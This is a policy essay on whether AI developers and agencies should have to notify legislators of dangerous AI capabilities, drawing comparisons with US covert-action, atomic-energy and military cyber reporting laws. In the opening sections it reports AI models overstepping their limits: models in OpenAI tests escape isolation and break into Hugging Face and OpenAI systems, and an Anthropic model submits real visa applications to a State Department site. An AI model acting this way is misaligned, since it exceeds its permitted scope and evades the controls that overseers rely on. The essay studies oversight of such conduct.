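# Requiring AI Companies and Agencies to Tell Legislators About Dangerous AI Capabilities

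## What it means to notify legislators, and what US law requires now

Legislative notification is a duty to inform specified legislators of a fact by a deadline. It gives them no power to approve or veto anything. The best-known US example is the statute requiring the President to tell congressional committees about covert action, which is activity abroad in which the government conceals its role. Whether to require similar notice about artificial intelligence has become a question because the companies that train the most capable models, which most AI laws call frontier developers, often learn of a danger before anyone in government does.

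An AI company might find in testing that its new model can break into well-defended computer systems, when it has not yet released the model and nobody has been harmed. As of December 2026, no general federal law requires the company to tell a government agency, the operators of the systems at risk, rival developers whose own models may soon have the same ability, or the members of Congress who would have to write any new law.

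### Capabilities, incidents and near-misses

A dangerous capability is something a model can do, such as aid a serious cyberattack or help make a weapon, whether or not harm has occurred. An incident is an event that has happened, such as a model acting outside its limits or a thief copying the model. A near-miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The company in the example has found a dangerous capability but has had no incident and, unless something went wrong during the tests, no near-miss.

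Developers look for capabilities mainly by testing models before release. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report the results of these tests, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behavior out of a model). Employees who use a model inside the company may also discover abilities that nobody had thought to test for. Developers also bring in outside evaluators. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports critics' complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of them, such as the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. The government does its own testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Early knowledge of a new capability therefore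 tends to be limited to very few organizations.

A test for a capability can itself cause an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of the risk. The models got around the controls that isolated them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. If the isolation had held, the models would have had the same capability, but a law that required reports only of incidents would not have required OpenAI to report it.

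Three months later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) introduced official terms for such events. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test AI agents, which are models equipped to act on their own. NIST houses CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

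The agencies define a control incident as an event in which the "significant uninstructed actions" of one or more agents breach explicit or implied rules, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hijacks an agent by hiding commands in a web page, the agent has followed instructions, and the agencies do not treat the hijacking as the primary cause of a control incident. The action need not affect anyone outside the company. A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

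In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in the older definition of a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or the information on it is the target. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) illustrates the difference with an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised, so this was hardly a cyberattack, but it fits the definition of a control incident well. If the practice form had loaded, the machine's open connection to the live site would arguably have been a near-miss.

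The definition of a control incident depends on the word "significant", and the agencies advise each organization to set its own criteria and severity scores. The company whose model misbehaved is therefore the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. The NSA (2026), announcing the same guidance, described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Under that wording, a breach that stayed inside a test environment might not count. The word "incident" alone is broader. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses it to cover cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse or malfunction, as well as unintended actions.

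More important for legislators, the October definitions leave out dangerous capabilities that a model shows when following instructions. If a model breaks into a test network because its testers asked it to, there is no control incident to report, however alarming the result, because the model followed its testers' instructions. The company in the opening example could follow the guidance on control incidents fully and have nothing to report.

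### Notification and its neighbors

Debates about AI reporting often confuse three duties: publishing information, reporting it to a regulator, and notifying legislators. Publication makes the information available to everyone, including people who would misuse it, and legislators have to notice it themselves. A report to a regulator goes to officials who may have the staff to check it and the legal power to act on it. Notification sends the information directly to particular legislators, so they cannot later claim they were not told.

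Official usage is looser. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. It contrasts this with information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. A notification in this sense need not reach a legislature. The October guidance also lists coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly as separate practices, but includes none specifically for Congress. Kolt and colleagues named agencies and White House offices as suitable recipients in the US government. Their criteria were information security, technical competence, the authority to make policy, and independence. Congress has some policymaking authority and independence, but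 it is fair to ask those who favor notifying it whether it can provide the necessary information security and technical competence.

Consultation and approval go further than notification. Consultation means asking legislators for their opinion while a decision is still open, and an approval requirement forbids going ahead until someone consents. The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a developer would need permission from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model. If the law required only notification, the developer could release the model the day after telling Congress. Legislators could hold a hearing, draft a bill or call the Commerce Secretary, but the notice itself would not block the release.

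The purpose of a report should determine which of these duties is appropriate. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie the reporting of cyber incidents to the public purposes it serves, and the same reasoning applies to dangerous AI capabilities. A hospital whose network is at risk needs technical detail, within hours if possible. A senator who must judge whether existing law is adequate needs to know what the model can do, how confident the testers are and what the company plans to do next, but probably doesn't need to know the method of attack.

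### Two routes to the legislature

A developer's information can reach legislators directly or through an agency. If the company informs the designated members or committees itself, no official can delay or soften the news, but legislators have to judge for themselves whether an interested party's account is accurate.

On the agency route, the company reports to an executive agency, which then informs legislators. The agency can test the company's claim, compare it with other companies' reports and remove details that would help an attacker. But the agency must also decide whether the matter is serious enough to pass on, so the law needs two triggers (legal tests for whether something must be reported) and two deadlines. If it sets only the company's trigger and deadline, the information may never reach legislators. A company-to-agency duty may also fail to cover cases like the opening example.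 *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would create a legal duty to report AI incidents that threaten national security, but only after deployment, and the company in the example has deployed nothing.

Neither route fits the case in which an agency makes the discovery itself. If CAISI tests a model and finds an ability that the developer missed, the developer does not know to report it, so any duty to tell Congress must fall on the agency. This case is the closest to covert action, because the executive branch holds the secret and might prefer to keep it. Such cases could become more common if the SAFE AI Act becomes law. According to Hashim and colleagues, this discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them.

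### The gap in federal law

In the September 2026 Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad US requirement that developers publicly disclose dangerous model behavior or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. They also found no incident-reporting system that generally requires companies to disclose dangerous behavior when they discover it. A company that finds something alarming in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless the finding also involves a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule.

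Several narrower duties cover parts of the ground:

| Source of the duty | What sets it off | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission rules | A public company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors; it then has four business days | Investors and the public |
| Data breach laws in all 50 states | A breach exposes certain kinds of personal information | The people affected, and in some states regulators |
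| Pending rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | A covered organization reasonably believes that a qualifying cyber incident has occurred (72 hours), or pays a ransom (24 hours) | CISA |

The critical infrastructure rule is not yet in force. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in November that CISA had missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule and that the White House had been reviewing the final version since October 1, 2026. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, but this power creates no routine duty to report. Every duty in the table is triggered by an event rather than by the discovery of a capability, and none requires a report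 to legislators.

The federal government once had a rule that came closer to this kind of notice. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told developers to give the government the results of their red-team tests, along with information about training and about who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Kolt and colleagues give its initial threshold as 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. Developers had to report test results whether or not anything had gone wrong, so the rule covered capabilities. But they reported to the executive branch rather than to legislators, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

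Its replacement is largely voluntary. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The accord is nonbinding, although Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the parties have since agreed to deadlines, including one at the end of December for hiring outside safety auditors. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that it then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag incidents to federal officials. Congress has passed no general reporting statute to back the disclosure requirement.

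Members of Congress have proposed several bills. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would make developers report dangerous capabilities. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one with incident-reporting requirements, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The SAFE AI and MONITOR texts followed around the start of December, along with Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and all three remain proposals. Some states, including California, have already passed laws that bind the largest developers.

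For now, Congress learns only what companies choose to disclose and what outsiders uncover. It has learned a good deal this way. The Hugging Face and visa episodes both became public because the developer reported them. It is much harder to know what has gone unreported. Johnson writes that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer of 2026. Outsiders are even less likely to learn of a capability that stays inside a laboratory, since there is no victim to complain.

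### What the disagreement is about

Proposals to close the gap have to address secrecy, timeliness and accountability. A detailed account of a dangerous capability can help someone else reproduce it. If notice arrives after a model's release, legislators may have little left to decide. And they cannot judge how a danger was handled if they never learn that the company or agency knew about it.

There are four views on what the law should do. Some people think public disclosure and ordinary congressional oversight, such as hearings and subpoenas, are enough. Others want the executive branch to collect reports by agreement with the companies, without waiting for a statute. A third group would have a specialist agency receive mandatory reports and pass summaries to legislators. The most demanding view is that designated legislators must themselves hear of a serious danger within days of its discovery.

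## How the President must tell Congress of covert action

Congress wrote the law on reporting covert action in four stages, in 1974, 1980, 1991 and 2010. Before each of the first three, most members had learned of an important operation only after it happened.

### The Hughes-Ryan Amendment

Until the mid-1970s, no law required intelligence agencies to keep Congress informed. Snider (2009), who was general counsel of the Senate Intelligence Committee when Congress rewrote the law in 1991, described the earlier practice to a House subcommittee in *Statement of L. Britt Snider*. In the early decades, small subcommittees oversaw the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and its director told them whatever seemed necessary to secure a budget or explain a story in the press. Snider found no case in which a director refused a request from a subcommittee chairman. But the subcommittees had never heard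 of the agency's mail opening, its preparations for assassinating foreign leaders or its drug experiments on unwitting people, and they "did not know enough to ask". The basic case for making the executive branch speak first is that legislators can't make much use of a right to ask questions if they don't know there is anything to ask about.

In September 1974, *The New York Times* revealed CIA operations against Chile's president, Salvador Allende. According to Progreso Weekly's *The CIA-in-Chile scandal at 50*, the story drew on a summary of secret testimony that CIA director William Colby had given to the House Armed Services Committee that April. The CIA's *Covert Action Reporting to the Congress*, a file on the legislation that followed, contains President Ford's public remarks on Chile and drafts of the amendment. It shows that in December the Senate passed a version that included changes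 the CIA had recommended. *Confrontation or Collaboration?*, a 2009 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives the Watergate scandal much of the credit for the legislation.

The Hughes-Ryan Amendment barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action unless the President personally found the action important to national security and reported that finding to the "appropriate committees" in a timely manner. *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Rollins and Lange, 2012) explains that most people took "timely" to allow notice after the operation.

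At first the appropriate committees were the armed services, appropriations and foreign relations committees of each house, six in total. The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, bringing the number to eight. The amendment did not specify how the President was to inform them, and Snider recalls that the process was haphazard and that committees only occasionally looked into what they had heard. In 1978 Frank Carlucci, the CIA's deputy director, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the requirement had made the agency's capacity for covert action "moribund". Carlucci had an obvious interest in a lighter rule, but the committee came to agree that eight committees were too many. *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1988* (1988), the committee's report on a later bill, called the duty unduly burdensome but noted that the executive branch had complied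 in all but two cases, both during the Iranian hostage crisis.

### Two committees and eight leaders

One of those two cases was the failed attempt in 1980 to rescue American hostages from Tehran. Fearing a leak, President Carter did not tell the intelligence committees beforehand, and the CIA director briefed them afterward. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, reacted by suggesting that future Presidents could inform a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

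Congress adopted a version of this idea in the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980, which let the President limit prior notice of especially sensitive activities to eight people, soon nicknamed the Gang of Eight. They are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and ranking member (the most senior member of the minority party) of each intelligence committee. The sponsors expected that Presidents would rarely use this option and that the eight would decide when to inform the full committees, under procedures the committees would write. The Congressional Research Service could find no such general procedures in the committees' rules, so the law provides for a restricted briefing but largely does not specify what its recipients may do next.

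The 1980 Act also cut the number of committees from eight to two and required agencies to keep both "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities. Rollins and Lange trace this phrase to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The sponsors explained that the phrase required agencies to report on their own initiative as well as answer questions. Senator Howard Baker secured a provision that an operation could start without the committees' approval.

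The 1980 Act did not specify what should happen when an operation grew. After the mining of Nicaraguan harbors disrupted relations with the Senate committee in 1984, CIA director William Casey signed an agreement to give the committee advance notice of significant new steps in programs it already knew about. The Congressional Research Service (2006) describes a 1986 addendum under which the committee would receive notice before the government supplied significant military equipment for the first time in an ongoing operation. Casey reportedly signed it several months after President Reagan had approved secret missile transfers to Iran, which the committee still did not know about. Both agreements made an exception for the "exceptional circumstances" that the Act contemplated. The committee later concluded that the agreements were neither law nor a clear commitment.

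### The rewrite after Iran-Contra

The Iran operation became half of the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials sold arms to Iran and diverted the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels without telling Congress. Investigators found several weaknesses in the law besides the delay. A statute required the CIA to have a presidential finding for covert action, but only an executive order required other agencies to have one. Reagan's chief of staff, Donald Regan, told Senate investigators that he did not know of the presidential directive on approving covert actions.

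Congress responded with the Intelligence Authorization Act for 1991. According to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*, the Act repealed Hughes-Ryan, gave covert action its first statutory definition, required findings to be in writing and prohibited retroactive ones. The finding requirement now covered every part of the government. Retroactive findings would defeat the purpose of a finding, which is to make the President decide before anyone acts, and would only protect people who had acted without one.

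The Act also limited the Gang of Eight option to covert action. Until then the law had allowed it for any particularly sensitive intelligence activity, although Snider says Presidents had used it only for covert action. Because the committees had to authorize the money for programs that collect intelligence, they thought all their members needed to know about those programs.

### The 2010 changes

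By 2009 the House Intelligence Committee wanted to abolish the Gang of Eight provision and let the intelligence committees write the rules for restricted notice. The White House said the President's advisers would recommend a veto. Congress settled for the Senate's milder amendments, which let the President still choose to restrict notice but attached conditions.

The President must now give the eight leaders written reasons for restricting notice, and must tell every other member of the two committees that a restricted notice exists and describe it generally, to the extent that the reasons for secrecy allow. Within 180 days, the President must either open the finding to all committee members or send the eight leaders a new statement of why access must stay limited. Each new statement starts another 180 days, and the law does not limit the number of renewals. The President must also record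 which members received a finding and the date they received it, which should at least make it harder to argue later about who knew.

### The rules today, step by step

The current rules are in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Section 3091, *General congressional oversight provisions*, makes the President responsible for keeping the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned. The President must also ensure that the committees hear promptly of any illegal intelligence activity. An agency may not withhold information from the committees on the ground that sharing it with them would be an unauthorized disclosure.

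Section 3093 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, sets out the procedure for covert action. It defines covert action as US government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad", where the government intends that its role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. The definition excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, and traditional diplomatic, military and law enforcement activities.

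These exclusions can cover activities that closely resemble covert action. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) gives the example of secret military preparations in a place where troops may later operate, which fall outside section 3093 because they count as traditional military activity. Congress has complained that the armed forces overuse this label and so avoid the intelligence committees.

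The President must determine in a written finding that a covert action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name each agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it, and must specify whether the government expects to use any outside party. It cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or any statute. In an emergency the President may decide before the finding is written, but officials must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. The 48-hour limit applies to this paperwork inside the executive branch, not to telling Congress.

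The President then has three ways to inform Congress:

- **Ordinary notice.** The President reports the finding in writing to both intelligence committees, as soon as possible after approving it and before the action begins.
- **Gang of Eight notice.** If limiting access is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States", the President may report the finding only to the eight leaders and any other congressional leaders the President chooses to include. This is still notice before the action begins.
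- **Delayed notice.** If the President has given neither kind of prior notice, the President must "fully inform" both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why no prior notice came.

Whichever route the President takes, the chair of each intelligence committee must receive a signed copy of the finding. Delayed notice goes to the full committees, so a President who tells nobody at first appears to lose the option of telling only the eight later, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The conditions for restricted notice were apparently meant to make early disclosure to a few people more attractive than telling nobody.

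After a covert action starts, the President must still give written notice of any significant change or new undertaking, in the same manner as for the original finding. Since 2010, the law has listed factors for judging significance, such as a risk to life, a large expense or a foreseeable risk of serious diplomatic damage if the activity leaked. These rules put into statute much of what Casey had accepted by agreement.

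Section 3092 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, requires agencies to keep the committees informed of significant planned activities and significant intelligence failures. Agencies must report in writing, state the facts, and explain why they matter. An intelligence directive generally gives an agency 14 days from its "final determination" that it should report the matter.

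Spending rules back up some of these duties. Hughes-Ryan had tied CIA money to both a finding and a report to Congress. Under present law, the general bar on spending for a covert action lifts once the President issues a finding, even if Congress has not been told. Congress has been stricter with controlled access programs, which are intelligence programs under special secrecy. Section 3091a of the U.S. Code, *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, prohibits an agency from setting up or funding one until it has notified the intelligence and appropriations committees and the four party leaders.

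### The dispute over withholding notice

Delayed notice exists because the two branches have never agreed on whether the Constitution lets a President keep a covert action from Congress. The 1980 Act was a compromise that avoided the question. Its main reporting duty applied only as far as was consistent with the constitutional powers of each branch. A separate subsection, without that qualification, required notice "in a timely fashion" whenever the President had given none beforehand. The Senate Intelligence Committee later acknowledged that the drafters had deliberately left some ambiguity to get an agreement. A letter in a White House (1989) file quotes Senator Jacob Javits as saying during the debate that Congress was "leaving that dispute for another day". Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill, told Javits that a President might claim constitutional authority to withhold prior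 notice but could not claim the same authority to withhold timely notice.

The dispute returned in December 1986, after the arms sales to Iran became public. In *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel defended Reagan's decision not to tell Congress about the sales. Its head, Charles Cooper, argued that the Constitution gives the President all executive power in foreign affairs, except where the text gives Congress a share. The Supreme Court had called the President the "sole organ" of the nation in international relations in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936). Cooper considered secret diplomacy and intelligence operations central to this power because disclosure can ruin them. He therefore argued that any doubt about a statute affecting the power should be resolved in the President's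 favor, and he found the word "timely" vague. He concluded that it left the President "virtually unfettered discretion" to choose when to notify Congress, and that notice could wait until it no longer threatened the operation's success.

The opinion is closer to a legal brief than to a balanced analysis. Cooper acknowledged in a footnote that he had written it under time pressure and had not tried to cover the arguments on both sides. He also noted that others regard the sweeping language in *Curtiss-Wright* as dicta (remarks unnecessary to the Court's decision), because Congress had authorized the embargo at issue.

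In its 1988 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee replied for Congress that covert action is not an exclusively presidential power, since Congress has to appropriate the money. It added that covert action can draw the country toward war, strain the armed forces or undermine existing laws, all matters the Constitution entrusts to Congress, and that Congress cannot exercise its powers over an operation it doesn't know about. The President would have to report an operation but could still start it over the committee's unanimous disapproval. The committee wanted only "an effective voice in the process". Its bill would have let the President notify only the four party leaders in the most sensitive cases, but with an absolute limit of 48 hours.

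The distinction between acting and reporting is a strong answer to the charge that Congress was trying to run foreign policy. It is a weaker answer to Cooper's narrower point that telling even a few people might sometimes ruin an operation. The committee replied that its security procedures were strict and that four leaders were few enough. How well legislators can keep such secrets is a factual question that constitutional interpretation can't settle.

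Over the following years, the two sides moved closer but did not reach agreement. A Reagan directive required officials to reconsider any delay at least every 10 days, but set no final limit. In May 1989, *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action* (Rostow, 1989) described a draft letter by William Barr, Cooper's successor. Barr interpreted the 1986 opinion as covering only extraordinary circumstances, such as risks to human life, and only for as long as they lasted. Yet in July Barr's office advised, in *Constitutionality of Proposed Statutory Provision Requiring Prior Congressional Notification* (1989), that Congress could not require, regardless of the circumstances, notice of every covert action paid for from the CIA's contingency reserve. President George H. W. Bush made a partial concession in an October letter sent to the Senate committee's chairman. He anticipated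 giving notice "within a few days" whenever he had not given it in advance, but said he would base any longer delay on his constitutional authority.

Congress accepted roughly these terms in 1991. It kept the words "in a timely fashion", did not enact the 48-hour limit, and removed the clause that made reporting subject to constitutional powers. According to Snider, the committees reasoned that any authority the President had to withhold notice existed with or without the clause. The members who negotiated the final text wrote that "timely" meant within a few days, but recognized that they could not stop a President from asserting a constitutional right to wait longer. The Belfer Center says Congress interpreted the phrase as two days, but that fits the failed 1988 bill better than the 1991 text. Robert Gates, then Bush's nominee to run the CIA, said he would consider resigning if a President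 waited more than a few days. The courts have not settled the matter, so the practical limit on delay comes from promises like his and the political damage of breaking them.

### The Gang of Four

Since 1991 the statutory Gang of Eight rule has covered only covert action. For other sensitive activities, mainly programs that collect intelligence, the executive branch often briefs just the chair and ranking member of each intelligence committee, known as the Gang of Four. Rollins and Lange found no basis for this practice in statute or in either committee's rules. The practice grew out of oral and often cursory briefings that agencies gave to senior members before the intelligence committees existed, and the committees' leaders have generally accepted it.

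Section 3092 requires agencies to inform the committees and does not provide for informing only their leaders. Officials who defend that custom rely on the section's opening words, which make the duty subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". James Clapper, as nominee for Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that this wording gave a director some latitude over how to inform the committee but not over whether to do so. He thought briefing only the leaders should be a first step in the most exceptional cases. Some critics argue that the custom is unlawful because no statute provides for it. The question became pressing when the George W. Bush administration told only small groups of leaders about its warrantless surveillance program.

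Some informality is defensible. Snider found it useful for an agency head to approach the committee's leaders first and discuss how many staff members to clear or when to brief everyone, as long as the full committee was eventually told. But a Gang of Four briefing carries none of the conditions that Congress attached to Gang of Eight briefings, such as written reasons, a review after 180 days and a general description for the other members. If Congress wanted a whole committee to hear about AI dangers, it would probably have to rule out leaders-only briefings explicitly, since officials have used them for decades without any statute.

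### The kinds of notice compared, and where AI differs

| Kind of notice | Recipients | Timing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action, ordinary | Both intelligence committees | As soon as possible after approval and before the action begins | Written report; signed finding to each chair |
| Covert action, Gang of Eight | Four party leaders and four committee leaders; other committee members get a general description | Before the action begins; review within 180 days | Finding with written reasons for limiting access; signed copy to each chair |
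| Covert action, delayed | Both intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion" | Full information and reasons for the lack of prior notice; signed finding to each chair |
| Significant change to a covert action | Same recipients as for a finding | Same timing as for a finding | Written notice |
| Other significant activities and intelligence failures | Both intelligence committees | Generally within 14 days of the agency's decision to report | Written facts and explanation of significance |
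| Gang of Four (custom only) | Chair and ranking member of each intelligence committee | No deadline in law | Usually oral |
| New controlled access program | Intelligence and appropriations committees and four party leaders | Before the agency sets it up or spends money on it | Notification |

Much of this could carry over to AI, including the written reasons, the record of who received what, and the rule that notice is not a request for permission. But the rules could not be copied exactly, because of two features of the AI case.

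A private company is often the first to discover a dangerous AI capability, whereas the covert action law puts the duty to report on the President, a single elected official with authority over every agency involved. A company has no such position, but it also has no executive power over foreign affairs, so it could not use the argument that has kept "in a timely fashion" vague for decades to justify staying silent. If CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, made the discovery, a President could try to raise that argument, but it would be weaker than it is for covert action. Cooper accepted in his opinion that Congress can usually justify demands for information from departments that it regulates and funds, and testing an American company's product has little in common with secret diplomacy. Secrecy also works differently, because the committees' security rules protect classified information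 and intelligence sources, and a company's test results need not be either.

The other difference is that the President decides on a covert action, whereas a company or agency discovers a dangerous capability. The President signs and dates a finding, so everyone knows when the duty to report begins, and Congress can be told before the action starts. Nobody can report a capability before discovering it, and the evidence may build up over weeks of testing, with no obvious day on which a suspicion becomes a fact. Legislators could make the duty to report begin with the first alarming result, with a confirmed one or with the company's decision to release the model. Only the last resembles a finding, because it is a decision with a clear date.

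The duty in section 3092 to report intelligence failures is the closer model, because such failures, like dangerous AI capabilities, come to light without anyone having decided on them. But the 14-day period starts only when the agency itself determines that it should report. If an AI law copied this arrangement, a company could not miss the deadline as long as it had not decided that it should report a test result.

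## Other duties to tell Congress about dangerous technology

Besides covert action, the executive branch must tell Congress about certain matters involving nuclear energy, military cyber operations, breaches of federal computer systems and accidents at nuclear plants. Some of these duties avoid the weakness in the rule on intelligence failures, where the deadline starts to run only when the agency decides that it should report, and one applies to a capability that nobody has yet used.

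### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear technology under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of the Commission's activities. Intelligence law later adopted that phrase. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 extended the duty to the Defense Department's work on atomic energy. Neither act specified which events required a report or set a deadline for reporting. Because the duty was continuous and covered everything the Commission did, officials could not argue that a matter was too minor to report, though they could argue about how much detail "fully" required.

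The committee could do far more than receive notices. Most joint committees only study a subject, but this one could send bills to both houses, and it came to control the authorization of the Commission's budget. Under the 1954 Act, it had 30 days to review agreements to share nuclear technology with other countries before they could take effect. It could also hire its own experts and technicians, so it did not have to rely on the Commission's account of its work.

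The committee's best-known intervention came after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. The Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners also opposed one. The committee knew about this secret debate while it was still open. Its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, and its staff director, William Borden, pressed President Truman to build the weapon, and in January 1950 Truman announced that work would go ahead. The military wanted the bomb too, so the committee may not have changed the outcome. But its members wanted to move faster than the agency they oversaw, which shows that informed legislators don't necessarily try to slow a dangerous technology down.

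The debate also leaked in November 1949, when Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the committee, mentioned the superbomb project on television before Truman had decided whether to pursue it.

In a more encouraging later case, committee members toured NATO bases in Europe in 1960 with Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist from Los Alamos, and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft under very light American guard. They urged President Kennedy to tighten control, and in 1962 he ordered electronic locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. The members had learned of the problem by visiting the bases with an expert, which suggests that staff and access mattered at least as much as the duty to inform.

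Withholding information from the committee could also hurt an official's career. Senator Clinton Anderson, one of the committee's leaders, accused Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Commission, of doing this. Partly for that reason, the Senate narrowly rejected Strauss's nomination as Commerce Secretary in 1959.

The committee lost its standing because it promoted nuclear power as well as overseeing it. By the 1970s critics considered it too close to the Commission and the industry, and other committees wanted a share of its work. Congress broke up the Commission in 1974. The House stripped the joint committee of its legislative powers in January 1977, and Congress abolished it by statute later that year. A specialist committee on AI would probably face the same risk, since the members most eager to serve on it might also be the technology's strongest supporters.

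### Military cyber operations and cyber weapons

Military cyber law comes closer to AI in its subject. In 2018 Congress classified secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, which took them outside the covert action rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, it did so partly to give the Defense Department more room to act without the stricter oversight that covert action brings. Separate notice rules still cover these operations, and the notices go to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. Congress has required quarterly reporting on cyber operations in general since 2013, and it added the other duties in 2017:

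| What sets off the notice | When the committees must hear |
|---|---|
| A sensitive military cyber operation | In writing, within 48 hours after the operation |
| Use as a weapon of a cyber capability approved for that use | In writing, within 48 hours after the use |
| Legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended as weapons | Combined results every quarter |
| A leak about a covered operation or capability | Immediately, as far as practicable; an oral notice needs a written one within 48 hours |
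| Offensive and significant defensive cyber operations in general | Briefing every quarter |

Section 395 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines a sensitive operation as one that US forces carry out with the intent to cause a cyber effect on a country or foreign terrorist organization that the United States is not openly fighting. The operation must also carry a medium or high risk of at least one listed kind, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection, unless the Secretary of Defense chooses to report it anyway. The Pentagon rates these risks itself, so it has some control over what the committees hear.

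The duty most relevant to AI is in section 396 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The military reviews whether a cyber capability intended as a weapon would be lawful under international law, and the Secretary of Defense must send the combined results of these reviews to congressional committees every quarter. The committees can therefore learn that a capability exists before anyone has used it, which few other notice laws allow.

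The original proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Bill 2807* (2017), was stronger because it would have required notice of each review within 48 hours of its completion. Its sponsors, the senior Republicans and Democrats on the House Armed Services Committee and its emerging threats subcommittee, wanted "a solid framework for Congressional oversight" of cyber operations outside war zones, according to House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith, Thornberry, Langevin, and Stefanik Introduce Bipartisan Cyber Oversight Legislation*. In its *Statement of Administration Policy* on the defense bill that carried the proposal, the White House objected that the Pentagon already briefed the armed services committees regularly, and warned that the notices could expose capabilities, discourage foreign partners and add needless paperwork. Congress kept the 48-hour deadline for operations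 but required only quarterly, combined results for the reviews.

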